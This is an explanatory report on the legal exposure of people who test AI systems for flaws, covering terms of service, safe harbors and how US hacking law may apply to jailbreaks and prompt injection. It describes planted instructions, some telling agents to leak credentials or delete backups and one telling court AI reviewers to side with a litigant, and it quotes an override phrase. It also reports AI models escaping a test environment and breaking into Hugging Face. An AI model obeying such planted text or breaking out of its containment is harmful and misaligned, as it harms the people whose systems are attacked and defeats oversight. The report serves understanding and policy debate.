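# Anonymity, vetting and legal exposure of people who probe AI systems for flaws

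## Who tests AI systems from outside, and what do they risk?

AI companies test their models before and after release, and so do many people who don't work for them. They look for ways a chatbot, an image generator or an AI agent (a model that takes actions such as browsing or sending email) can go wrong, for example by giving out dangerous instructions, leaking private data or obeying a stranger. Here, a tester is anyone outside the developer who does this, whether or not the developer invited them. Some testers are invited and use their own names, while others work under an alias without asking permission.

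Much of this testing breaks rules that testers accepted when they opened their accounts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the policies of seven AI developers and found that leading companies' terms of service prohibit independent testing for most sensitive flaws. Companies write those terms to deter abusers, but the terms also cover honest testers. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbor, a commitment not to punish good-faith testers who keep to stated conditions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) later took up the idea.

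### Red teaming, jailbreaks and a recipe for flan

Red teaming means testing a system by acting as an adversary would. In computer security, a red team is authorized to imitate an attack. AI researchers use the term more loosely to cover testing for harmful or biased output as well as security holes, and they often apply it to testers who have no authorization.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer's rules forbid. A universal jailbreak works on a set of forbidden questions, while an ordinary one might work on just a single question.

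Prompt injection is text that makes a model disregard its earlier instructions. It's direct if the user types it, and indirect if the model reads it in a document or web page. Cameron Mattis, an executive at the payments company Stripe, tried a harmless indirect injection by adding a line to his LinkedIn profile that asked any language model reading it to include a flan recipe in its message. A recruiter then sent him a job pitch with a full flan recipe in it, according to NDTV's *Job seeker Cameron Mattis outsmarts AI recruiters with flan recipe trick*. The recruiter had presumably set up software to read profiles and write pitches, and the software also followed the instruction in the profile. A developer who goes by tmuxvim used the same trick to get recruitment spam in Olde English, addressed to "My Lord", according to Tom's Hardware's *LinkedIn user hides AI prompt injection in bio*.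 Neither needed a login to the recruiters' software.

### Why an AI flaw is unlike an ordinary software bug

Someone who finds a security hole in a bank's website has crossed a boundary and can typically reach something that isn't theirs, such as other customers' records. Someone who jailbreaks an AI system has usually just typed text into the company's own interface and received text back. Any other account holder could do the same, and the tester hasn't accessed anyone else's data.

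What makes the result a flaw is that a policy forbids it. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, define a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviors that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This puts a jailbreak tester in an odd position. The company that writes the policy largely decides what counts as a flaw, and the tester who demonstrates one has, almost by definition, broken the policy. (AI products also have plenty of ordinary bugs, like faulty login checks, and for those the customs of software security carry over fairly well.)

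Flaws in AI systems can also be harder to repair than those in conventional software. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone enters database commands where a website expects data. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by making the database treat whatever arrives in the field as data. A language model receives instructions and data as one run of text, with no such division between them, and predicts what comes next. David C therefore argues that there may never be a complete fix for prompt injection, only ways to make attacks rarer and less damaging.

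The same flaw can affect many developers' models. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and saw little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors. A tester who wants every affected company to know has to report the flaw to each one, on forms that range from 7 to 53 fields.

A safety report can also serve as a recipe for misuse, because the prompt a company needs to reproduce a jailbreak is all an attacker needs to use it. Security researchers have long faced this problem with working attack code, and they commonly keep the details private for a set period, often 90 days, while the company prepares a patch. That works less well when no full patch is coming. Sometimes the output itself is the danger, as when an image generator produces child sexual abuse material, which may be illegal even to possess as evidence or to submit to the company.

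Most findings are far less serious. But Anthropic's *Fable safeguards jailbreak framework*, published in 2026 as a basis for discussion, starts by acknowledging that there is no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. A tester and a company can therefore disagree in good faith about whether a finding is trivial or dangerous.

### The people who do it

Invited experts have the most access. Anthropic has let government teams from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute test its systems at several stages of development, as it described in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI picks outside red teamers through an application process and commissions work from them, sometimes for as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support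 ‘good faith’ AI research*.

Academics mostly test products that are already on sale, through ordinary accounts. When Longpre and colleagues talked with other researchers in 2024, they found that the work concentrated on two families of models. Researchers chose OpenAI's models because they were capable and widely used, and Meta's Llama models because anyone could download them and test them on their own computer, without an account that a company could close.

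Bounty hunters work through bug bounties, which are programs that pay outsiders for reports of flaws within a stated scope. Software companies have run them for years, but in August 2024, Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* reported that no tech company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot output. Such programs now exist, but their scope varies. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* pays for reports of agents taking harmful actions but excludes jailbreaks. Anthropic takes reports of jailbreaks that unlock hacking help from its model Fable 5, through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programs for others.

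Journalists and artists tend to test AI systems for problems that affect their own trade. The artist Reid Southen, with Gary Marcus, tested the image generator Midjourney and found what they called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account, as described in the 2024 safe harbor paper, which he co-authored. The New York Times probed OpenAI's models for its copyright suit, and OpenAI alleged in court that the newspaper had hacked them.

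Hobbyists are harder to count, partly because many use pseudonyms. A pseudonymous tester has a lasting alias that carries a reputation, while an anonymous tester has no lasting name. *Summon a demon and bind it*, a study in the journal PLOS ONE, draws on interviews with 28 people who had tried to manipulate language models, conducted between December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. The group included software engineers, artists and someone who worked on a cannabis farm, according to PsyPost's *LLM red teamers*. Curiosity and fun drove most of them, along with some concern about harm. The researchers define red teaming as "non-malicious", and in an article for NVIDIA they call it "never malicious". That works as a definition, but it would be a weak description of everyone who writes jailbreaks, since people with bad intentions seldom volunteer for recorded interviews.

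Commercial security firms test under contract. If a bank hires a firm to attack its chatbot, the firm has the bank's permission, but the underlying model often belongs to another company with its own terms of use.

Gray-hat testers, who test without permission but don't intend harm, belong to several of these groups. They can be professors as well as hobbyists.

### What can happen to them

A tester faces four separate exposures, and different people control each.

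| Exposure | Who can impose it | What they need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criminal charge | A public prosecutor | A criminal law, and proof in court |
| Civil suit under a statute | The AI company, or someone else with a legal claim over the test | A law that lets private parties sue |
| Claim for breach of contract | The company whose terms the tester accepted | The terms of service, and a court |
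| Loss of the account | The company that runs the account | Usually just its own decision |

A company's legal safe harbor covers only its own lawsuits. The company can complain to the police, but it can't bring criminal charges or promise that nobody else will. In the United States, the law most often in question is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, which has criminal and civil parts. In 2022, the Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, meaning testing that aims to find and fix flaws and takes care to avoid harm. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

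Private parties can also sue under the CFAA and under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which bans circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Someone other than the AI company can bring such a suit, so HackerOne's 2026 safe harbor commits participating companies to support researchers if a third party pursues them over authorized work.

A company can bring a claim for breach of contract without relying on a hacking law. AI companies publish acceptable use policies, which list forbidden uses, and their terms of service normally make those policies binding. Most terms are written in legal language, but Midjourney, in terms quoted by Longpre and colleagues, warned anyone whose knowing infringement cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You."

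Losing the account is the most likely of the four risks for most testers, though it sounds like the mildest. The company can ban someone without going to court. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) points out that an outsider can study a social media platform partly by reading public posts, whereas only account holders can see a generative AI service's output, and the company decides who can have an account. A ban therefore ends the research and any other work the person did through that account.

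The published evidence is incomplete but fits this ranking. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public interest research, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity. Apart from OpenAI's accusation against the Times, their examples of legal action come from conventional security and social media research. They also warn that their sample leaves out people whom the risk had already deterred, and this deterrence is the hardest harm to measure.

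### Known, admitted, protected

People who debate anonymous testing often confuse three questions: who knows the tester's name, whether the tester has permission to test, and whether the tester escapes punishment afterwards. The answer to one does not always determine the answers to the others.

The public, a reporting platform and the AI company may each know something different about a tester's identity. Anthropic asks some users for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. According to its *Identity verification on Claude*, an outside firm called Persona holds the images, and Anthropic can consult them there, for instance to review an appeal. Anthropic says it shares identity data only with its fraud-prevention partners, unless legal process requires more. A tester whom the public knows only by an alias may therefore have a passport on file. Only 3 of the 12 reporting systems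 in the *FLARE-AI* survey let the reporter stay anonymous, and even there, a report that quotes the prompt may be enough for the company to find the account that sent it. By contrast, a professor who downloads an open model and publishes under her own name is publicly identified but has no account to lose.

Under vetted access, a company lets people test its systems or use restricted capabilities only after checking their identity and purpose. A publicly announced bounty can also be selective. Anyone could apply for the jailbreak bounty that Anthropic announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), but only people the company invited could take part.

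Protection is decided after the testing, and being given access doesn't guarantee it. The safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues propose depends on what testers did, such as whether they reported promptly and left other people's data alone, not on who they are. Its legal part is a promise not to sue, and its technical part is a promise not to close accounts over good-faith testing. A stranger whom no company had approved could still qualify, but would probably have to come forward to claim protection, because somebody has to judge the conduct.

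### Testing the model, or testing with it

Some people who run into AI companies' enforcement are using a model to look for flaws in other software or to take devices apart, not testing the AI itself. For such users, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* loosens the safeguards on some models if they are security professionals who prove their identity and describe their work. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw that access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

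These users face much the same account risk, but their legal position differs because the likely complainant is whoever made the other software. In October 2026 OpenAI banned a researcher who goes by log4j for "cyber abuse" after he used its coding tool, Codex, to reverse-engineer Samsung televisions. He said he had only worked on his own device. Koebler (2026), in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, found that other users of Codex and of Anthropic's Claude had faced similar blocks, and quoted an OpenAI engineer, Tarun Gogineni, who called them "mostly accidental" and blamed "difficult decision boundaries". OpenAI restored log4j's account after 11 days and apologized, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026).

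The boundaries are hard to draw because the same request can come from a tester checking whether a model will write attack code, a security professional who needs that code for an authorized job, or a criminal who wants to use it.

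## Is it a computer crime to talk a model past its rules?

Talking a model past its rules probably isn't a computer crime in the United States if the tester has a valid account and gets back only text that the company didn't want the model to write. The answer changes if the tester reaches another person's data, uses somebody else's login or breaks something. But *AI Gone Rogue*, an August 2026 client alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), reported that no court had ruled on whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) applies to frontier AI models, meaning the most capable ones.

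### The elements of the offense

Congress passed the CFAA in 1984 as a fairly narrow law against breaking into computers and later widened it. It now prohibits seven categories of conduct, according to *Cybercrime and the Law*, a Congressional Research Service primer (Berris, 2023). If the law covers what testers do, it does so mostly under section 1030(a)(2)(C), on obtaining information, or section 1030(a)(5), on damage.

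Someone commits the information offense by intentionally accessing a protected computer, without authorization or beyond the authorization they have, and getting information from it. Courts have read "protected computer" to include practically any computer on the internet, so an AI company's servers qualify. A tester who downloads an open model and runs it on her own machine is in a much better position, because she can authorize her own use of that computer.

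Most of the legal difficulty concerns authorization. Congress never defined "without authorization", and the law professor Orin Kerr, in *Norms of Computer Trespass* (2016), listed seven federal cases in which guilt depended on a dispute over the phrase. Courts generally take it to mean access without permission. The companion phrase, "exceeds authorized access", covers people who have some permission, such as ordinary chatbot subscribers.

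Obtaining information is easy to prove. Seeing the data is probably enough, without copying or removing it, according to *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, in which Siva Kumar, Albert and Penney analyze prompt injection under the statute provision by provision.

A prosecutor has to show that a tester meant to access the computer, but courts generally don't require intent to cause harm. So wanting to find and fix flaws is no defense if the access was unauthorized.

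Damage means "impairment to the integrity or availability" of data or a system. Courts mostly hold that leaking information, even if it's confidential, isn't damage, but that slowing a system down can be. In *Pulte Homes* (2011), a federal appeals court found that a union's campaign of calls and emails had damaged a company's systems by reducing the company's ability to send and receive its own. By that standard, a prompt that gets a chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions does no damage, but one that takes the service down for other users does, and one that leaves the model giving other people false answers may well.

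Section 1030(a)(5) contains three versions of the damage offense. Part (A) covers knowingly transmitting a program, information, code or command and thereby intentionally causing damage. It can apply to someone with a valid account. Parts (B) and (C) cover only people who intentionally access a computer without authorization. Part (B) applies if they recklessly cause damage, and part (C) applies if they cause "damage and loss". Because part (C) requires both, a leak by itself shouldn't be enough, although Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest that loss alone could satisfy it.

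To sue under the CFAA, a company must normally show at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to the offense, assessing the damage and restoring the system, so a few days of engineers' time could reach that figure. The Supreme Court has suggested that loss should mean technological harm, but Pfefferkorn (2022), in *New law journal article on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, reported that lower courts had followed the suggestion only where their own precedents already read "loss" narrowly. Her research concerned the risk that a company might count the cost of fixing a flaw as a loss caused by the tester who reported it.

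### Van Buren and the "areas" of a language model

Nathan Van Buren, a police officer, searched a police database to sell what he found to a buyer who turned out to be part of an FBI sting. He had permission to use the database for police work, and prosecutors won a conviction by arguing that searching it for an improper purpose exceeded that permission. The Supreme Court reversed the judgment 6–3 in June 2021, according to SCOTUSblog's *Van Buren v. United States*.

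Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion, as quoted by the policy blog Project DISCO, calls the test a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". A person either can or cannot access a computer system, and either can or cannot access certain areas within it. If the gate is up, using the system for a forbidden purpose doesn't violate the CFAA. Someone exceeds authorized access only by obtaining information from areas that are off limits to them, "such as files, folders, or databases".

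That nearly ended the theory that breaking a website's terms of service is itself hacking, which would have been very dangerous for testers. But in footnote 8, as the Cato Institute pointed out, the court declined to decide whether only code can limit access, or whether a contract or policy can too. A contract might therefore still matter if it bars someone from a whole part of a system, but it shouldn't if it only restricts what they do in a part they may enter.

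The areas of an office computer are easy to identify, but a chatbot is harder to divide into areas. In a typical system, the user's message first goes through a safety filter. The provider's software combines it with hidden instructions (the system prompt), the model generates a reply, and another filter checks the reply before the user sees it. A subscriber clearly has permission to type in the box. In some sense she must also have permission to use the model, since every reply comes from it. The system prompt looks more like a separate area because the company wrote it and keeps it from users, but the model processes it and the user's message as a single text.

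Siva Kumar and colleagues find two strands in the Van Buren opinion that lead to different results. Some passages are about "entering" an area, and on that reading a jailbreaker enters no new area. The researchers compare the jailbreaker to a thief who talks through a closed door and tricks someone inside into telling him a secret. Other passages are about obtaining off-limits information, regardless of how the person gets to it. On that reading, tricking a model into disclosing such information could violate the law. The court drew its examples from ordinary computers, so lawyers can argue either way.

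### Is a refusal a gate?

Ido Kilovaty, a law professor at the University of Arkansas, argues in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (2024) that talking a model past its rules is a computer crime. An AI company puts code between its users and forbidden content, and Kilovaty counts getting around that code with prompt injection as going through a closed gate. He says the reply counts as information whether the system stored it or generated it on the spot. He also argues that an elaborate adversarial prompt shows intent, because nobody writes one by accident. In his example, an AI system refused to write a social media post encouraging drunk driving, then wrote it after researchers added a string of characters built to manipulate it.

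Kilovaty argues that the law should treat prompt injection like SQL injection because both get a system to do something that its code would normally prevent. Kerr has called SQL injection "unauthorized and illegal".

A typical SQL injection retrieves records that the database already held and wasn't supposed to show, so the comparison works well when someone talks a chatbot connected to a company's customer files into reading them out. But the drunk-driving post didn't exist until the model wrote it. Van Buren refers to information "located in" particular areas of a computer, and it's hard to say where a text was located before it was written. Kilovaty may be right that generated text satisfies the "obtains information" element, but it would still be unclear which closed area the text came from.

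He also describes content restrictions as "hard-coded". That is roughly true of some, such as a filter that runs as a separate program. But a model's own refusals come largely from training, which makes the model likely to refuse in certain situations without a programmer writing a rule for them. It's a stretch to say that someone who gets a different answer by rewording a question has bypassed code.

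Kilovaty himself raises another difficulty. He reports that Kerr would treat bypassing code as a crime only if the code is a "real barrier" and not a "speed bump". A password check is a real barrier on any view. A refusal that the user can get past by trying again looks much more like a speed bump. A filter that skilled testers fail to bypass for months is harder to classify. If legality depends on the strength of the safeguard, a tester can't know whether a test is legal until she has run it, and her legal risk is lowest when she tests the weakest safeguards.

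Kilovaty accepts that the line is hard to apply to AI. He suggests that courts may need a new approach to authorization that looks more at the user's state of mind and at how dangerous the content is. That might make a sensible new law, but the CFAA doesn't grade information by danger. Value does matter, because obtaining information worth more than $5,000 can turn the misdemeanor into a felony (a separate test from the $5,000 of loss in a civil suit). Kilovaty isn't sure how anyone would price the output of a manipulated chatbot. In a longer article, *Hacking Generative AI* (2025), he proposes ways to focus prosecution on a limited set of harmful and dangerous injections. Most testers would be fine if prosecutors followed that proposal, but a company bringing a civil suit wouldn't have to follow it.

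Siva Kumar and colleagues think the risk of liability depends on the tester's access to the system. If the tester had no right to use it at all, they think a prompt that retrieves information would "almost surely" lead to liability. If the tester has a valid account, they call liability plausible but not definitive. Their view follows Van Buren more closely than Kilovaty's argument does, and it explains why invited red teamers, who have consent, don't face this risk.

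Even so, their broader reading of "off limits" may be too broad. They acknowledge that it could cover getting past a simple safety filter, or even a restriction in the terms of service. If so, a company could turn almost any rule about output into an access restriction by writing it down, and Van Buren would have very little effect. A court that wanted to avoid this would probably look for a firmer barrier than a refusal, such as a login or a division between accounts.

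A tester could also argue that typing English sentences is speech protected by the First Amendment. Courts have held that source code is protected expression, but they give the government more room to regulate what code does than what it expresses. One appeals court has denied protection to instructions that the sellers of a computer program wanted users to follow mechanically. A prompt goes to a machine that will act on it, so a court might well treat it like code.

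The closest precedent is *MBTA v. Anderson*. In 2008 the Massachusetts transit authority tried to use the CFAA against MIT students who planned a conference talk on riding the Boston subway for free. It argued that the talk would "transmit" information that could damage its computers. At a hearing, the judge thought this was probably a misreading, since the statute lists "information" alongside technical terms like "code" and "command". The parties settled, so he never wrote an opinion on it.

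Siva Kumar and colleagues think a CFAA damage claim over a plain-language prompt like "Ignore your instructions" would probably fail under the First Amendment, even though earlier constitutional challenges to the law have had little success. The argument is weaker for someone who uses the same words to extract customer records, because the company would be objecting to the extraction of the records.

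### What federal prosecutors have agreed not to charge

The *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* section of the Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors, dated May 2022, resolves several of these doubts in testers' favor, but only for federal criminal cases. Prosecutors may charge someone with exceeding authorized access only if code or configuration, rather than terms of service, divides the computer into areas. The person must also have entered an area that was closed to them unconditionally and known the facts that made it so.

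When the Department of Justice announced the policy, it listed acts that aren't enough for a charge by themselves, including using a pseudonym on a social network that bans them and creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites. The second example matters to people who test for bias. In 2016, researchers who planned to use false information and fake accounts on employment websites challenged the CFAA's access provision as unconstitutional in *Sandvig v. Sessions*, before anyone had prosecuted them.

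For a subscriber with a valid account, this part of the policy is more useful than the better-known exemption for security research, because it doesn't depend on the tester's motives or the kind of flaw she is looking for.

But a company can withdraw its permission. If it sends an unambiguous written notice to stop, and the person receives and understands it, the department will treat that person as unauthorized from then on. A tester who opens a new account under another name after such a notice loses much of the policy's protection. Whether an ordinary suspension email counts as notice probably depends on its wording.

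The manual also makes the "speed bump" defense less useful. Prosecutors can cite the presence of a safeguard, even one that didn't work, as evidence that the defendant knew the access was unauthorized. They might use a string of refusals the same way against a jailbreaker, but they would still have to identify the area that was closed to the defendant.

The research exemption goes further, because it can apply even when the access was unauthorized. Prosecutors should decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant was doing, and meant to do, good-faith security research. The manual takes its definition of that research from a 2021 recommendation by the Register of Copyrights. The person must access the computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability, and must design the work to avoid harm to individuals and the public. They must also use the results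 primarily to promote the security or safety of that type of product or its users. Looking for flaws to extort the owner doesn't qualify.

It's doubtful whether this covers testing for bias or harmful output. The definition mentions "safety", but only as a use for the results. The testing itself must concern a security flaw or vulnerability, and a hiring model's preference for men isn't one in the usual sense. A jailbreak is a closer fit, since it defeats a safeguard. HackerOne's framework of January 2026 extends to people who study safety and "unexpected" AI behavior, CyberScoop reported, but companies that adopt it can't bind a prosecutor. The gap should rarely matter to a bias tester with an ordinary account, because she hasn't exceeded her authorization under the policy. It could matter if she continued after a written order to stop, or if her test exposed other people's records.

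Jenner & Block's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* (2022) warned that the policy has no effect on civil suits or state hacking laws. States have their own versions of the CFAA, and California's closely resembles it but defines "access" more broadly. The policy also gives defendants no rights they can enforce in court, and the Justice Department can rewrite it at any time. Prosecutors must, however, consult the department's computer crime section before bringing CFAA charges. They can't charge someone with exceeding authorized access against that section's advice unless the Deputy Attorney General's office approves.

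The department hasn't replaced the policy with anything specific to AI. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) still cited it as the current standard in October 2026. A June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs the Attorney General to prioritize CFAA cases against people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally. The order creates no new offense and doesn't mention good-faith research. Its description fits people who use AI to probe other companies' software better than people who jailbreak chatbots. At the state level, *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) found that all ten bills regulate developers and none contains a safe harbor for AI-assisted security research.

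### When an AI agent does the clicking

Many testers now work with AI agents, which raises the question of who is accessing the system. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, partly answered this question on August 4, 2026, in *Amazon v. Perplexity*.

Perplexity's Comet browser has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for users. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the CFAA and its California equivalent to keep the Assistant out of its customers' password-protected accounts. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stay out of those accounts, reasoning that Amazon hadn't authorized the access, regardless of what the customers had agreed to.

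The appeals court vacated that order after looking at how the Assistant works. It takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's computer communicates with Amazon. The court held that "access" means entering a computer system, and that the user was the one who had entered Amazon's. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's description of the Assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for using agents. It applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favor.

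The court ruled narrowly. It didn't consider whether the access was unauthorized or whether Amazon had suffered $5,000 of loss, as ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) explains, and the lawsuit continues. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) says the result might be different for a more autonomous agent, or for one that contacts a website directly from the developer's servers. Amazon can still bring other kinds of claim and regulate its customers through its terms of service.

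This is good news for companies that build agents but more mixed for people who use them. If the user is the one who accesses the site, a tester who sends an agent to probe someone else's website is probably responsible for that access and can't easily shift the responsibility to the agent's maker. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, asked what the ruling means for Perplexity's users and whether Amazon could bring CFAA claims against them. A tester who uses the agent only on her own accounts and websites faces much less legal risk.

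An agent can also break into a system without any human telling it to, as happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, who used to run the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit and helped develop its policies on good-faith research, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" for such incidents under the present law. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, disagreed. He argued that after several such incidents, companies can no longer claim not to know what their agents might do.

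Cohen and colleagues think there may be a recklessness case against a company that switches off a capable model's safeguards and leaves the model connected to the outside world. The same theory could in principle apply to an independent tester. But the provision they rely on, section 1030(a)(5)(B), applies to someone who *intentionally* accesses a computer without authorization and then *recklessly* causes damage. Proving recklessness about the damage is not enough without also proving intentional access.

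Cohen and colleagues also cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-replicating program had spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. Morris had built his program to spread, whereas a careful tester tries to keep an agent contained. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their risk assessments and containment measures before a test, and independent testers would also benefit from keeping such records.

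### Four cases

The table applies the elements to four people who might all describe themselves as testers.

| Tester | Authorized access? | Information obtained? | Damage? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subscriber who elicits forbidden text | Yes, unless a refusal closes off an "area" | Yes, the reply | Not from the text alone |
| Subscriber who extracts another person's data | Yes to the service, perhaps not to the data | Yes | Not from disclosure alone |
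| Someone using a stolen key | No | Yes, any reply | Only if the use impairs the system |
| Someone who plants text that a stranger's agent reads | Usually enters nothing of the stranger's | Only if the agent sends something back | Depends on what the agent does |

A subscriber who gets a chatbot to explain how to hotwire a car faces the least legal risk. She used her own account, and a prosecutor who followed the manual wouldn't find that she had entered a closed area. The AI company could still sue on Kilovaty's theory if it could show $5,000 of loss, but the court would have to set a new precedent because a chatbot produced some text. A breach-of-contract claim would be easier. Even OpenAI's allegation that the New York Times had "hacked" ChatGPT came up in a copyright case, not a CFAA suit.

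When a tester obtains another person's data, it matters where the data was and what the tester knew. A chatbot showing a tester another customer's conversation is close to the Justice Department's example of a chargeable case, in which someone who has permission to use only his own account gets into someone else's. Getting in through a chatbot is unusual, but the company's software does separate customers' accounts. A tester who comes across one record unexpectedly, stops and reports it has a good claim to the research exemption, but one who goes on to collect a thousand records would have trouble showing that the work was designed to avoid harm.

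Suppose the model outputs a stranger's phone number that it memorized during training. No account boundary protects the number, which is stored in a model the tester has permission to query. She hasn't exceeded authorized access if that means entering a closed area, but she may have if obtaining off-limits information is enough. Siva Kumar and colleagues use private training data as their main example of this uncertainty, which neither the Supreme Court nor the Justice Department has resolved.

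Using a stolen API key is the easy case, because the user has no permission to be on the company's servers. The key is a string of characters that identifies a paying account to those servers. Even a harmless prompt is enough for the information offense, because any reply is information. Good intentions don't help in court, but they might help with a prosecutor, since the research exemption isn't limited to people with permission. Someone who finds a key in public code, checks once that it works and warns the owner might qualify. A month of red teaming at the owner's expense would be much harder to present as avoiding harm.

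The CFAA applies least well to planted text. Cameron Mattis only edited his own LinkedIn profile to add his flan instruction. If anyone accessed a system, it was whoever ran the recruiting software, and they didn't know about the instruction. Siva Kumar and colleagues think this limits liability for indirect injection generally, because the person who accesses the system isn't the one with bad intent. The Ninth Circuit's view that an agent's user does the accessing seems to support them.

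The same gap could protect people who are not joking. Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions* describes hidden text that directs agents to leak credentials or delete backups. Deleting backups is damage, and part (A) of the damage offense doesn't require the attacker to access anything. The attacker must still have knowingly caused the transmission of a command, and the defense would say that the victim's own agent fetched it. But a court has found that a company knowingly caused a transmission by placing a cookie, a small tracking file, on a customer's computer. *Morris* suggests that a person can be guilty of damage done by a program that needed no further help from him. So someone who plants a destructive instruction and expects agents to obey it is taking a real legal risk. A tester can demonstrate the same flaw with a harmless instruction, such as a request for a recipe.

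Courts have begun to punish people for planting text aimed at AI systems, using rules other than computer crime laws. In May 2026 a Brazilian labor court sanctioned two lawyers who had hidden white-on-white text in a petition to manipulate the court's AI system, according to Kilpatrick's *Prompt Injection Hacking*. In August a Connecticut judge reading a paper case file noticed odd white space in motions from a man representing himself. It contained instructions for any AI reviewing the motions to agree with him. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) reports that the judge sanctioned him under the state's rules requiring good faith in court filings.

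## What other laws can a tester break?

Longpre and colleagues explain that jailbreaking a chatbot usually breaks the company's terms of service, whether or not it is a computer crime. A company that sues for breach of contract doesn't have to show that the tester got past a gate or into an off-limits area of its system. It has to show that the tester accepted the terms and broke them, and it generally has to prove a loss to win more than a token sum.

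### What a breach of contract costs

Good intentions are no defense to a contract claim. The company's main difficulty is proving a financial loss, because US courts award contract damages to make up for losses, not to punish. A subscriber who gets a chatbot to explain how to hotwire a car has paid for her account, and the company would struggle to show what the explanation cost it. It could count the hours its staff spent investigating her. It might also blame her for the loss of customers who left after she published her findings, and that loss would often be its real grievance.

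Courts may resist contract claims that seek damages for published criticism. In 2023 X, the social media company, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over reports on hate speech. X said the nonprofit had broken X's terms by collecting posts automatically, and it sought compensation for lost advertising. In March 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the suit, finding that X was trying to punish the nonprofit for its speech. X appealed. The case did not involve an AI model, but a company that sued over an embarrassing jailbreak report would face a similar objection.

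A company's terms can also set in advance the sum a user owes for breaking them. In late 2024 X introduced terms that charge $15,000 per million posts to anyone who accesses more than a million in a day. Courts tend to enforce such clauses if the sum is a reasonable forecast of a loss that would be hard to measure, and to reject them if the sum works as a penalty.

Some companies care more about stopping the tester than about money. They can ask a court for an injunction, and a tester who disobeys it risks fines or even jail for contempt.

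### What became of OpenAI's "hacking" allegation

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in late 2023, using ChatGPT output that closely matched its articles as evidence. In February 2024 OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss parts of the suit and alleged that the Times had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2024) quotes OpenAI's claims that getting the results took tens of thousands of attempts, and that the Times exploited a bug with deceptive prompts that broke OpenAI's terms of use.

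But OpenAI didn't accuse the newspaper of breaking any anti-hacking law, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times ‘Hacked’ ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024). It used the word "hacked" to attack the newspaper's evidence. If the Times needed thousands of tries and a bug to make ChatGPT reproduce its articles, ordinary users would rarely see copied articles, and the copying would do less harm to the newspaper's business. The Times answered in March that it could draw out memorized stories by typing just the first few words or sentences of an article, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024).

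Despite the allegation, the judge let the main copyright claims go ahead in April 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by July 2026 the Times and 16 other media organizations had asked the court to sanction OpenAI for allegedly withholding evidence. OpenAI can still argue that the outputs were unrepresentative. The episode is good evidence that an AI company will bring up its terms of use when a test produces something damaging, but weak evidence that AI companies will sue over prompting.

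### Is a safeguard a digital lock?

Section 1201 of the DMCA bans circumventing any technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Congress was mainly worried about piracy, but AI services run on software, which is normally copyrighted. Bypassing the measure can be illegal even if the person then does nothing unlawful with the work.

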